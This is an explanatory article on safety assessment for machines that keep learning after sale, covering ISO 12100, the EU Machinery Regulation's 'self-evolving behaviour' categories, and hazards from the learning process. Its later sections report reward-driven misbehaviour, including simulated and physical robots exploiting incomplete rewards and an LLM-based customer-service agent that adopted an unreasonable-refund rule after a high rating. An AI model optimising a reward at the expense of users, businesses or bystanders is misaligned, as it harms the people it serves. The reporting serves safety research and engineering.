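# Hazards from machines that learn after sale and depart from the manufacturer's hazard analysis

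## How a manufacturer analyses a machine's hazards before sale

Machinery safety is the branch of engineering that studies how machines injure people and how to prevent it. Its central practice is a hazard analysis before sale, in which the manufacturer works out how the machine could hurt someone, judges how severe and how likely the harm would be, and changes the design where the danger is too great. For most of the subject's history, machines behaved the same way after sale as they had in the factory. Some machines now contain software that keeps learning from the place where they work. After some months, a robot that adjusts its own grip or a vehicle that finds its own way round a warehouse may behave in ways that nobody considered during the analysis. Engineers and lawmakers have begun to deal with these hazards, starting from the older procedure.

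Two texts set out the procedure. The first is ISO 12100, a general standard on machine safety published in 2010 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) reproduces it unchanged. The second is a European Union law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation. Its Annex III contains the same steps in nearly the same words, so this section describes them once, using a petrol lawnmower as the example.

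### Limits, hazards and risks

The designer first defines the machine's limits, which are the uses, foreseeable misuse, space, speeds and lifetime that the assessment covers. The mower's intended use is cutting grass with an adult walking behind. Its foreseeable misuse is any other use that results from what the Regulation calls "readily predictable human behaviour", such as tipping the mower up with the engine running to clear wet grass. Under ISO 12100 the designer also considers how far the machine moves, how much room people need around it, how long its parts last, and whether it will be used in wet or dusty conditions. The assessment also covers visitors and children, who may come near the machine knowing nothing about it.

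The next step is the hazard analysis, in which the manufacturer identifies the hazards the machine may generate and the situations in which they could hurt someone. A hazard is a potential source of injury or damage to health. The mower's blade is a hazard even when the mower is locked in a shed, and a hazardous situation arises when someone puts a hand under the deck. Some hazards, such as noise, are present whenever the machine runs, while others appear without warning, such as a stone thrown by the blade. The designer has to look for hazards in each task and at every stage of the machine's life, from transport to scrapping. Many of the tasks listed in the standard take place when the machine is not doing its normal work, such as cleaning, clearing a jam, looking for a fault and restarting after a stop.

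ISO 12100 states that a designer can take measures only against hazards that somebody has identified, so all the later steps depend on hazard identification. If a hazard is missing from the list, the manufacturer will not estimate its risk, guard against it or mention it in the instructions.

For each hazardous situation, the designer then estimates the risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Severity covers how badly people are hurt, from slight injury to death, and how many. Probability depends on how much time people spend near the hazard, how likely the dangerous event is, and how likely they are to get out of the way. With the mower, the user's feet are close to the blade for the whole job. A foot seldom slips under the deck, but when it does, the blade moves too fast for anyone to pull back. The designer must consider both the most likely injury and the worst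 foreseeable one, even if the worst is improbable. Useful figures are often lacking, so many estimates are no finer than "low" or "high". Under the standard, the designer cannot presume that a risk is low because there have been no accidents.

The designer then evaluates the risk, deciding whether it needs to be reduced. The designer may compare the machine with a similar one already in use, but only if the hazards, technical specifications and conditions of use are comparable. The standard gives the example of two band saws, one for cutting meat and the other for wood. Even if the saws are very similar, the designer still has to assess the risks that come with the different material.

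### Reducing the risk, in order

A protective measure is a design feature, guard, device or instruction that removes a hazard or reduces a risk. Both texts set the order in which the designer must try these measures.

The designer first tries to remove hazards through the design itself. A battery mower has no hot exhaust or petrol tank, so it cannot cause exhaust burns or fuel fires, and the user does not have to remember any precautions against them. Design cannot remove the hazard from the blade, because a harmless blade would not cut grass. For such hazards, the designer adds guards and protective devices. A guard is a physical barrier, such as the steel deck over the blade. A protective device reduces the risk by some other means, such as a bar on the handle that stops the blade when the user lets go.

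Stopping in this way is a safety function, which means it carries out a protective measure and its failure could raise the risk. If the cable behind the bar seizes, the mower still cuts grass normally but is more dangerous.

The last resort is to give users information, such as instructions to wear stout shoes, protect their ears and stop the engine before reaching underneath. The measures come in this order because those built into the machine tend to keep working, whereas guards can fail, instructions can go unread, and people can defeat protective devices, for example by holding down the bar on a mower with string. The designer is supposed to consider why people would do this, because they are more likely to bypass a device that slows the work or is awkward to use.

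After each measure to reduce risk, the designer estimates and evaluates the remaining risk again and checks whether the measure has created a new hazard. The manufacturer must tell users about the risk that remains at the end of this process. It must also keep a record of the assessment and update the information behind it as the design develops or when the machine needs modifying.

### The assumption underneath

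The manufacturer's risk assessment produces a judgement about a machine that behaves within the range the manufacturer considered, called the assessed behaviour. This judgement is useful on the assumption that the machine sold will behave like the machine assessed, apart from wear and faults.

The assumption that a machine will not learn new behaviour after sale is implicit in ISO 12100. In the Standards Malaysia text, a machine either performs its intended function or malfunctions. The listed causes of malfunction include a failed component, a software error, a disturbed power supply, vibration, an unusual workpiece and a damaged floor, but not learning. The list is illustrative, so a careful designer could add learning, but nothing prompts the designer to do so. The limits on time concern parts that wear and the intervals between services. The evidence for estimating risk, such as accident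 histories and users' experience, is useful only if the machine remains the kind of machine that produced it.

The assumption holds for a lawnmower, because a designer can foresee that the blade will go blunt and the cable will stretch. The standard also covers deliberate changes, since the designer has to return to the assessment after a modification. It does not obviously cover a change in behaviour that happens without wear, a fault or a deliberate modification.

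ISO has been revising ISO 12100, its general standard on machine safety. The second draft, ISO (2025), adds "unintended self-evolving behaviour of applied artificial intelligence" to the causes of malfunction. It also has the designer consider limits on the use of AI, such as the type of training data, when setting the machine's limits. The first two drafts both failed the vote. IBF Solutions' *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026), a set of slides giving France's objections, lists two unresolved points, the guarding of transmission parts and the notion of "tolerable risk", neither of which concerns learning. The addition seems likely to survive, since Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026), a preview of the third draft, still lists it. In September 2026 Certifico reported that the 2010 edition remained in force, and that the Machinery Regulation could begin to apply on 20 January 2027 without a general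 standard to match it.

Learned behaviour does not fit easily under malfunction. The 2025 draft defines malfunction as a machine's failure to perform an intended function. A vehicle that has learned to deliver goods faster performs its intended function better than on the day of sale, so on a literal reading it is working normally, even if it alarms people nearby. The word "unintended" is also ambiguous here, because a manufacturer can intend a machine to learn without intending everything that results. The European Union instead requires the manufacturer to assess the hazards it can foresee at the time of sale as part of the machine's intended evolution.

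### Some terms from machine learning

Machine learning produces software from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2021), a technical report on applying ISO 12100 to machine learning, divides the process into training and inference (the engineers' word for using the trained software).

Training produces a model, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. To train a model to recognise pallets, engineers feed in photographs along with the right answers. A computer measures the model's error, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. After enough rounds, the model is mostly right about photographs that were not in the training set. Nobody has written down what a pallet looks like, and it is very difficult to work out from the numbers how the model recognises one. A designer who wants to know what the model will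 do therefore has to rely heavily on testing.

Using a trained model means running it on new inputs, for example giving it a picture and getting an answer. Running a model does not in itself change it. A machine with machine learning inside may have stopped learning before it left the factory, though people often suppose that all such machines learn as they operate.

A policy is the learned rule a machine uses to choose its actions from what it senses. Engineers write it as *a* = π(*s*), where *s* is the state that the sensors measure (position, load, distance to the nearest object) and *a* is the action, such as a steering angle and a speed. A policy's output moves the machine and so can injure someone directly, whereas a model that recognises pallets only outputs a label.

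A frozen model is a learned model that no longer changes once the machine is in use. Unless its makers have built in some randomness, it always gives the same output for the same input, so the tests done before sale remain good evidence about the machine in the field. A frozen model can still be unpredictable, because a new building may supply inputs that no test covered, but its rule for turning inputs into outputs stays the same. That is no longer so with continued learning, which is any change to a machine's learned parts while it is in use, whether the machine makes the change on board or receives it as an update.

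Reinforcement learning, a common way to train a policy, is learning by trial and reward. The designer chooses a numerical reward, such as one point for each pallet delivered, less a little for every second taken. The machine acts on its current policy and the software records the reward. An algorithm then alters the policy so that actions that led to high totals become more frequent. Because the algorithm uses the total over time, it can favour a detour that brings more reward later over a short cut that brings some reward immediately. To find out whether another action would bring a higher total, the machine has to try it, which engineers call exploration. A bad trial in a simulator does no harm, but each trial on a warehouse floor moves a real machine among people.

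### A driverless warehouse truck

For example, a manufacturer might assess a 500 kg driverless truck that carries goods around a warehouse. The assessment covers fixed routes on a dry, level floor at 1.2 m/s, about walking pace, with warehouse staff on foot nearby and occasional visitors. The main hazard is the moving truck, which could strike a person or crush one against the racking. The injury could be serious, and people cross the truck's routes all day.

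The maker has dealt with this in the prescribed order, starting with a design measure, low speed. Next comes a protective device, a laser scanner that sweeps a beam across the space in front of the truck and measures distances from the reflections. The truck's most important safety function is to brake to a standstill when someone enters a field reaching 1.3 m ahead. The maker chose this length for a truck travelling at 1.2 m/s, and it stays the same whatever the truck is doing. The remaining measures are lines on the floor, staff training and a service interval for the brakes.

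The 2021 ISO report compares a similar truck with and without AI choosing its routes and speeds. Without AI, the truck follows set routes, mostly apart from people, and its brakes wear at a predictable rate. With AI, its routes and speeds vary, nobody can predict where in its permitted area it will meet people, and brake wear is only partly predictable. The hazard is still collision, but the risk may grow because the truck may go faster, accelerate harder, turn suddenly or drive where there is too little clearance. ISO's truck is better equipped than the imaginary one, with a detection field that adjusts to its actual speed and position and a speed cap that keeps any contact with a person from doing harm.

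ISO concluded that the ISO 12100 method can fully deal with the risks that AI brings to machinery if the manufacturer addresses them within the use and limits it has specified. Its report does not apply to machines designed to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects, so the conclusion covers only machines that stay within limits set in advance.

Now the maker of the imaginary truck lets it learn its own routes and speeds, with a reward for quick deliveries. The scanner has no learned parts and works as before, and nothing is worn or faulty. After a few weeks, the truck drives past the packing benches, where it never went before, and exceeds 1.2 m/s in the long aisle. A faster truck needs more distance to stop, so the scanner's field, which is still 1.3 m long, may now be too short.

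## What counts as a machine that changes its own behaviour

The driverless truck started using new routes and speeds without a repair, a fault or a new program. For the change to outlast a single trip, the truck had to store it as numbers or records that its software uses the next time it drives. Whether anyone can notice and undo such a change depends largely on where the machine stores it.

Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, survey research on human-shaped robots that go on learning after delivery. They describe such a robot by five components: its policy; its perception, meaning the models that interpret sensor readings; its memory; its workflow, meaning the way it divides a job into steps; and its body, meaning what the software assumes about the joints, sensors and motors. A learning procedure, which they write as E, uses experience to replace the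 old version of these components with a new one:

new state = E(old state, experience, θ)

The symbol θ stands for the settings of the learning procedure, which a slower process may adjust. The five components stay fixed over the milliseconds and seconds in which the robot acts, and the learning procedure changes them over hours to months. A robot that steers round a dropped box has not evolved in this sense unless it also changes its later behaviour, for example by keeping clear of the same spot for the next month.

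Nguyen and colleagues count an update as self-evolution only if it comes from the robot's own experience or from human feedback, if it lasts, and if the robot can start the process itself. Continued learning is a wider term that also covers retrained models sent out by the manufacturer. Both kinds of machine are still unusual, since most humanoid robots, according to the survey, keep the models they had on delivery.

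### Where the machine stores the change

Changes to a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, are the hardest to interpret. A technician can see at once that two copies of the file differ, but finding out what the machine will now do differently takes testing, and the tests may miss it. Anyone who has kept the old copy can restore it, but the machine then loses everything useful it has learned since. The same weights are also used for many tasks, so training on one task can make the machine worse at another. A truck retrained on narrow aisles may get worse at crossing open floor. Nguyen and colleagues allow for this in their mathematics by penalising the robot for losing earlier abilities and, separately, for changing faster than anyone can verify.

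Engineers can avoid some of this trouble by leaving the main weights unchanged and training a small add-on module that adjusts the model's output. The numbers in the module are no easier to interpret, but there are fewer of them and they are kept in one place. If the module works badly, a technician can remove it, leaving the original model intact. Nguyen and colleagues found that research on humanoid robots is moving towards small, reversible modules like this.

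Maps and memories are often easier to inspect. A supervisor can view a warehouse truck's map on a screen, and may notice and delete a passage through the packing area. A robot's skill library may be a list of named skills, and its workflow may be a readable sequence of steps. But Nguyen and colleagues also count as memory the learned model a robot uses to predict the results of its actions, which consists of weights and is therefore harder to inspect.

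Controller settings are numbers that control things such as how hard a motor pushes to correct an error in position. There may be only a few dozen, each with a name and a sensible range, so a technician can read them and restore the old values. But the old values may no longer suit the machine if it changed them to make up for a loose joint.

A reward function may be the easiest part to read, since it can be a single line of arithmetic, but its effects are harder to see because it acts only through later learning. If a truck's software gives speed more weight in the reward, the truck drives no differently until training has changed the policy. After that, undoing the change in driving requires someone to restore the old reward and also restore or retrain the policy.

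An update learned from a fleet of machines can end up in any of these places. It differs from other changes because the experience behind it comes from other sites, and fleet learning can create hazards of its own. It should be the most visible change, because it arrives as a numbered release that the manufacturer can test beforehand and withdraw later. However, a truck's owner may learn little from the release number about how the truck will behave.

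These places also affect one another. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a robot that adds a new task to its skill library and then needs a different control policy to perform it. Undoing only one of these changes could leave a combination that nobody has tested. It therefore helps to keep a record of what the machine learned from, as well as copies of the result. The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), whose member bodies test machinery, warned in its *General Principles for Assessing the Safety of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) that a system that learns in use needs continuous checking, and that its makers would have to record the new data to trace a problem later.

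### Changes with other causes

Wear changes a machine's physical parts but not what it has learned. However, a truck that learns to brake earlier as its brake pads thin may hide the wear from the people who service it. A fault occurs when a part fails to do its job, such as when a scanner stops reporting distances, whereas continued learning can be dangerous even when every part works.

Tampering is a change that somebody makes to a machine without authority. The Machinery Regulation has separate requirements against malicious outsiders, but tampering is hard to distinguish from learning if an outsider deliberately feeds a learning machine misleading experience, because the machine then makes the harmful change through its ordinary learning procedure.

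A planned software update is continued learning only if it changes a learned part, for example by retraining the truck's policy. New hand-written code for the truck's display does not count. In the preamble to the Regulation, the European Union asks manufacturers to include in the risk assessment any software updates they foresee at the time of sale. An unforeseen update that creates a hazard and requires certain new protective measures may be a "substantial modification" under the law.

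A frozen model in unfamiliar conditions is the case most easily confused with continued learning. In both cases, a bystander may see a machine that has worked well for months do something strange, but with the frozen model only the situation is new. Tests before sale cannot rule out such behaviour. DGUV pointed out that nobody can fully describe in advance the roads on which a self-driving vehicle will travel, and that even a far-reaching analysis can miss exceptional situations.

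A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how serious such an omission can be. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped with her beneath it. It then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise explained in a recall report filed with the US road safety regulator the following month that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over out of traffic. Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions because it clears the road, but with a person under the car the only safe response was to stay still.

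Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software. It did not attribute the error to anything the taxi had learned on the road, and the recall covered vehicles that had never been in such a collision. Whether the part at fault was a trained model or hand-written code, the software responded wrongly to a situation its makers had not adequately provided for, and it would have done so on its first day in service. Freezing a model prevents a machine from drifting away from its hazard analysis but does not address hazards the analysis missed.

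### "Self-evolving behaviour" and Annex I Part A

The European Union's Machinery Regulation covers some of these machines under the phrase "self-evolving behaviour", which it does not define. The phrase could cover only machines that keep learning in use, or any machine with a trained model, including one that stopped learning in the factory.

The choice decides who must check certain machines before sale. For most machinery, the manufacturer carries out its own conformity assessment, which shows whether a product meets the law's safety requirements. For the products in Annex I Part A, a notified body, an independent testing organisation approved for the work by a member state, must take part. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists the six categories in Part A. Four are mechanical products: removable transmission devices, the guards for them,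 vehicle lifts, and cartridge-operated tools such as those that fire nails into concrete. The other two concern safety functions that have self-evolving behaviour and use machine learning, with one category for safety components sold separately and one for systems built into a machine.

Both machine-learning categories cover only safety functions. Learning to pack boxes faster does not bring a robot under Part A, even if its arm could break someone's wrist. A learned system that stops the arm when a hand comes near may well fall under it.

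Even then, the outside check is limited. In the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), the testing organisations agreed that for a built-in system they would assess only that system, not the complete machine. If a metal press contains a learned hand detector, the notified body examines the detector, while the manufacturer remains responsible for judging whether the press stops in time after the detector detects a hand.

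### The case for each reading

The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" favours the narrow reading. A model that no longer changes is not evolving, and it did not evolve by itself in the factory either, since engineers chose the data and ran the training. The Regulation refers to self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches", and "self-evolving" would be redundant there if every trained model were self-evolving. *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French technical reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, also treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties.

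The manufacturer's duty to assess foreseeable hazards also suggests that frozen models do not count. Annex III, as quoted by IBF Solutions, refers to hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's self-evolving behaviour, and a frozen model has no future evolution to assess. In 2021, DGUV had already distinguished frozen systems from those that continue learning, so the distinction was not obscure when the legislators chose their words. An earlier draft of the list covered all software ensuring safety functions, expressly including AI systems, so the final wording must be narrower.

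The final list is narrower than the draft, but there is still a good case for the broad reading, under which it covers every kind of machine learning. The preamble excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which seems to describe conventional code. A neural network trained to recognise people doesn't fit that description well, since nobody programmed the rule by which it recognises them. The legislators may have wanted to remove only ordinary software from the draft list.

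The European Union's reasons for requiring outside assessment also support the broad reading. It cites the systems' "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", which may make harm more likely or more severe. A person detector whose weights are fixed still depends on its training data and is still opaque. If few of its training photographs showed people crouching, it may fail to stop the machine for a crouching worker.

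Intertek supports the broad reading in *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025). It argues that a system counts because its behaviour is learned and adaptive, regardless of when the learning took place, so even a policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen would count. It also observes that only a small subset of AI systems keep learning in operation, which suggests that the narrow reading would leave the two categories nearly empty. However, Intertek sells compliance testing and would gain from the broad reading, and it refers to "expert interpretations" without naming any experts.

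Few machines fall into these categories, but that is weaker evidence than it looks. Under Article 6 of the Regulation, the European Union can add a category with a serious potential risk to Part A when standards are lacking, or when existing risk assessment methods are uncertain for a new technology. Neither condition requires the machines to be common, so legislators could reasonably have listed safety functions that learn in use before many manufacturers tried to sell them.

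Supporters of the broad reading can also cite the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Committee for Standardization* (2024), where officials wrote that high-risk AI in machinery "translates into" safety systems with self-evolving behaviour. High-risk AI is a category in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and it includes systems that do not learn in use. But whether an AI safety component counts as high-risk depends partly on whether the product needs third-party assessment. The officials may have been referring only to the entries in Annex I that require one, without taking a position on what those entries cover. The draft also carried a warning that the Commission had not adopted or endorsed it.

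The narrow reading seems to fit the law's wording better, but the broad reading is more consistent with its purpose, because the main concerns in the preamble also apply to frozen models. A court could reasonably adopt either.

### What the official bodies have settled

The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation, but none of the first four draft chapters is devoted to AI. They cover protection against corruption of software and control systems, seats and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, these drafts appeared on 19 October 2026, and the Commission's expert group on machinery approved them on 5 November. The editorial group had not fully agreed on the draft about AI safety functions, and the text on autonomous mobile machines was also unfinished.

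The subgroup responsible for AI had 41 members in late 2025, when the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025) reported plans for three drafting teams. By April 2026, there was such a "wide variety of positions" that the subgroup's leader had written a basic proposal for everyone to comment on (Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026*, 2026). The Editorial Group does not list the positions, so the meaning of "self-evolving" may be only one of several disagreements.

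The expert group's minutes do not define the phrase either. At the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), officials confirmed that a notified body is obligatory for everything in Part A and that the guide will not be binding. The group wanted the guide to concentrate on AI and cybersecurity. A year earlier, at the Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), officials had explained that binding interpretation is a matter for the Court of Justice. At the same meeting, a representative of the European standards bodies said that few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems, so a test case may take some time to arrive.

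The notified bodies have not settled what "self-evolving" means, although they have settled what they will examine and what AI expertise they need. Manufacturers may therefore receive different answers from different notified bodies when the Regulation begins to apply in January 2027.

In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI took machinery out of most of the AI Act to avoid overlapping rules. It required the Commission to write equivalent requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. It did not settle the meaning of "self-evolving", which will probably also affect which machines have to meet those requirements, because high-risk status depends partly on third-party assessment. If the Court adopted the narrow reading, the Commission could still use its power to add categories to Annex I to list frozen safety models explicitly.

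### Three machines under both readings

The two readings differ most on a person detector that was trained before sale and has not changed since. Suppose a manufacturer builds a camera into a truck, along with a neural network that stops the truck when it recognises a person. On the broad reading, this is a learned safety function in Part A, and a notified body must assess it. On the narrow reading, it is outside Part A, and the truck's maker may be able to certify the whole machine alone.

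The gap is smaller if another company sells the same detector separately. Devices that detect people are in Part B of Annex I, so their manufacturer can certify them itself only by fully applying recognised European standards that cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, reported in August 2026 that no such standards yet dealt with AI under the Regulation. The seller would therefore probably need a notified body in January 2027 on either reading, and the dispute would start to affect it once the standards appeared.

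The second machine is a truck that redraws its map of the warehouse every night from the day's laser scans. Many mapping programs use geometry and statistics that engineers wrote by hand, with no trained model. A truck with such a program changes in use, as the narrow reading requires, but it is outside Part A on both readings if the map only helps it choose a route, because that is not a safety function. The truck could come within Part A if the maker used machine learning to draw the map and let the truck rely on the map to decide where it may shorten its scanner's protective field.

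The truck that learned to drive faster than 1.2 m/s may also fall outside Part A, because its scanner is conventional and its learned policy only chooses routes and speeds. One could object that keeping to walking pace was a protective measure, so the policy took on a safety function when it began controlling speed. That objection is reasonable, but it depends on what "safety function" means, not on what "self-evolving" means. In either case, the manufacturer must still assess the truck's intended evolution.

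The third machine is a robot arm that an operator teaches by leading it through a packing task. If the arm only records the path and repeats it, this is ordinary programming by hand. If its software trains a policy on several demonstrations, so that the arm can pack boxes that were not in them, the arm has learned in use. It is less clear whether the arm has evolved by itself, since it learns only when somebody teaches it. Nguyen and colleagues call this "passive" self-evolution, but they also require a robot to have some means of starting the process itself, so the arm is borderline even under their definition.

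If the arm learns only how to pack, the question does not matter under Part A, because packing is not a safety function. It matters if the operator's demonstrations also teach the arm how close it may come to a hand before it slows down. The broad reading then covers the arm because it uses a trained model. The narrow reading should cover it too, if it is meant to catch behaviour that changes after the assessment. But a notified body could not examine demonstrations that no operator had yet given. It could examine only the learning procedure and any limits the manufacturer had placed on what the arm can learn.

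## Hazards that come from the learning process itself

Anyone who examines a learning procedure instead of a finished behaviour needs to know how the procedure can create hazards even when it works as designed. The reward may leave out something that matters. The machine may try something dangerous in order to learn from it, or lose an old safe response while it trains on new work. A controller that keeps retuning itself may start to amplify the movement it is meant to damp.

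### A reward that leaves something out

Reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward, so anything the designer left out of the reward has no influence on the result. Suppose the maker of the driverless truck gives it one point for each delivery and takes off 0.01 for every second. The truck can reach the loading bay by two routes. One passes the packing benches, where people step back without looking, and takes 60 seconds. The other goes round by an empty aisle and takes 75 seconds. The rewards for one trip are:

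past the benches: 1 − (0.01 × 60) = 0.40

by the empty aisle: 1 − (0.01 × 75) = 0.25

Once the truck has tried both routes often enough for the software to estimate these totals, the algorithm sends it past the benches more and more often. Neither total accounts for the people working there. The hazard is still the moving truck, but the hazardous situation is new, because none of the fixed routes the manufacturer analysed passed the benches.

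Deducting points for hitting someone may not keep the truck away from the benches. Suppose a collision loses the truck 100 points, and one trip in 10,000 past the benches would end in a collision. The average deduction is 100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.01 a trip, which leaves 0.39 for the route past the benches, still far more than the 0.25 for the empty aisle. The empty aisle scores higher only if the truck would hit someone more often than about once in 670 trips. At one trip a minute, day and night, a collision every 10,000 trips means roughly one a week, which no employer would accept. Many algorithms would also not lower the score of the route past the benches until a collision had happened. A bigger penalty or a deduction for passing close to people would change the result, but the designer must already have thought of the people at the benches to include either.

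In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) observed the effect of such an omission on a physical robot. They trained a policy in simulation to move two joints of a KUKA industrial arm so that its tip reached one of four targets and stayed there. They then let the policy keep learning, both in a realistic simulation and on the real arm, one target at a time, with 100 attempts at each. The reward depended only on the distance to the target. A separate signal recorded each attempt that ended because a joint reached its safety limit.

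When the software learned from the reward alone, the reward improved slightly, but the arm learned to speed up, overshoot the target and run into its joint limits, and further training did not correct this. When the software also learned from the cost, the arm slowed down near the target, or kept away from a target that lay close to a joint limit. Both versions started from the same policy, so the difference in behaviour came from including the cost. The reward formula may itself have encouraged the overshooting. The arm lost points at every time step for its distance from the target, but lost no more once it hit a limit and stopped, so ending a poor attempt quickly could score better than approaching the target slowly. The test conditions were mild, with joint speeds capped at 20 degrees a second and nobody in reach.

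Programs without a body can go wrong in the same way. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied software agents, programs that use a large language model to carry out tasks. These agents also changed themselves based on experience, and the researchers call such changes "misevolution" when they lead to harm. In one simulation, a customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests and kept a record of its actions and customers' ratings. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its answers stayed about equally safe until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and adopted the rule that refunds bring high ratings. A single rewarded incident could have this effect because the ratings left out the interests of the business.

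Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 short histories of past successes and failures in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven language models as memories. In more than 60% of cases, leading models repeated whatever had scored well before, even where it harmed the user or the business. In one case the model reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Without memories, none of the models gave an unsafe answer. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the percentage measures how readily a model follows a misleading record, but it is weak evidence of how often a working agent would build up such a record on its own.

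### Trial and error among people

Suppose the truck makes ten decisions a second and explores by making one in every hundred at random. It then makes a random decision every ten seconds on average, or 360 an hour.

Most of these random choices do no harm, because at 1.2 m/s the truck travels only 12 cm before its next decision, which usually corrects the last. But if someone is within the truck's reach 2% of the time, about seven random choices an hour will happen while they are there, or more than 50 in an eight-hour shift. A few of these will be a swerve or a burst of speed in the wrong direction, even though such a move is very unlikely on any one decision.

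The hazard analysis of a machine that does not learn does not easily account for exploratory actions, because a truck that swerves in order to learn is neither working normally nor malfunctioning. Exploration also makes the estimate of how likely people are to get out of the way less reliable, because people who share a building with a machine tend to rely on its usual behavior, and a random action departs from that behavior without warning.

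Real algorithms seldom use a fixed percentage. Many draw each action from a probability distribution and make fewer bad trials as the policy improves, but the early bad trials still have to happen somewhere. Domberg and Schildbach (2026) acknowledge in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* that a reinforcement learning agent has to make a mistake several times before it can learn not to repeat it.

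They tested their method on a physical one-tenth-scale model car, which earned reward for forward speed and lost it for hitting the edge of the track. The policy had been trained for 10 million steps in simulation. On the real track, where the car made 20 decisions a second, it drove jerkily, came too close to the walls and crashed. The software constantly compared its predictions with what happened, and started retraining when the error became abnormally large. After about eight minutes the driving was stable. The car then learned to go faster, and once more speed brought little extra reward, it began to take corners more tightly. The whole adaptation took a little over half an hour.

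Domberg and Schildbach then pulled socks over the rear wheels to reduce their grip. The car slid and sometimes spun in the corners until the policy settled on a slightly lower speed. A few crashes are acceptable with a toy-sized car on an empty track. A 500 kg truck that learned the same way would make its mistakes in the warehouse, where they could hurt people unless another part of the machine prevented it.

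The early crashes also show the limits of practising in a simulator first. Ten million simulated steps prevented most of the car's beginner errors, but not those caused by differences between the simulated track and the real one. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, points out that a failed trial on a physical robot may also break the hardware or do something irreversible.

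### Losing a safe response

Suppose the truck learned in a simulator to slow down at blind corners. Its owner then rearranges the warehouse, and for two months the truck works only in open aisles. Every night the software retrains the policy on the day's records, shifting the weights slightly towards whatever earned more reward. Some of the weights that made the truck slow down at corners also affect how it steers in an aisle, so the algorithm changes them to improve the steering. The records include no blind corners, so nothing in them counteracts the effect of these changes on how the truck takes corners. When the owner sends the truck back to the old part of the building, it may take the first blind corner at full speed.

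When a machine learns something new, it can get worse at something it learned earlier, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. A manufacturer can easily miss this in a truck that passed its corner test before sale, because the result is still on file. In a fixed machine, a change to the steering in one place would not affect braking in another unless the two shared a part. In a learning machine, both depend on the same weights, so the test result can go out of date even though nobody worked on the function it covered.

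Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control*, studied forgetting and safety together using only simulated robots. One was the HalfCheetah, a flat running figure with a front and a back leg. It earned reward for the distance it covered, and the safety rule was a speed limit. After every million time steps, the researchers removed or restored a leg to simulate a breakdown or a repair. They ran the sequence five times with each of three learning methods.

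The first method, constrained policy optimisation, seeks the highest reward that keeps the expected cost of speeding under a set amount. It has no means of protecting what it learned earlier. The second method does protect old knowledge, through a technique called elastic weight consolidation. After each task, the software estimates how much each weight mattered to it. In later training it minimises

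L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_new is the error on the present task, θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θᵢ* is its value at the end of the old task, Fᵢ is its estimated importance to that task, and λ sets how strongly the software keeps weights near their old values. The penalty for changing a weight grows with its importance, so unimportant weights can change almost freely. The third method, Safe EWC, also reduces the reward whenever the robot breaks the speed limit.

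These were the average results for the undamaged robot. The speeding cost grows with the time the robot spends above the speed limit. Forgetting is the percentage of its reward the robot lost between leaving a task and returning to it.

| Learning method | Speeding cost | Forgetting | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | 787 | 46.6% | 2,034 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 25,044 | 26.1% | 4,690 |
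| Safe EWC | 680 | 19.6% | 2,693 |

The robot protected only against forgetting exceeded the speed limit because running fast brought more reward. The robot that kept to the limit lost nearly half its performance each time it returned to a task. Safe EWC did better on both counts. The results also depended on the robot. With a simulated four-legged robot, forgetting under constrained policy optimisation was only 15.1% when the robot was undamaged. Under the two methods with elastic weight consolidation, the robot performed better when it returned to two of the three tasks than when it had left them, apparently because it was still learning to walk.

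These percentages measure the robot's skill at running, and losing a skill need not make a machine more dangerous. For example, a robot that can no longer run cannot exceed a speed limit. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey of how safety changes as AI systems improve themselves. They are more concerned about the reverse case, in which performance rises while a previously reliable safety constraint weakens. An owner who monitors only the delivery figures would see the improvement and miss the weakened constraint.

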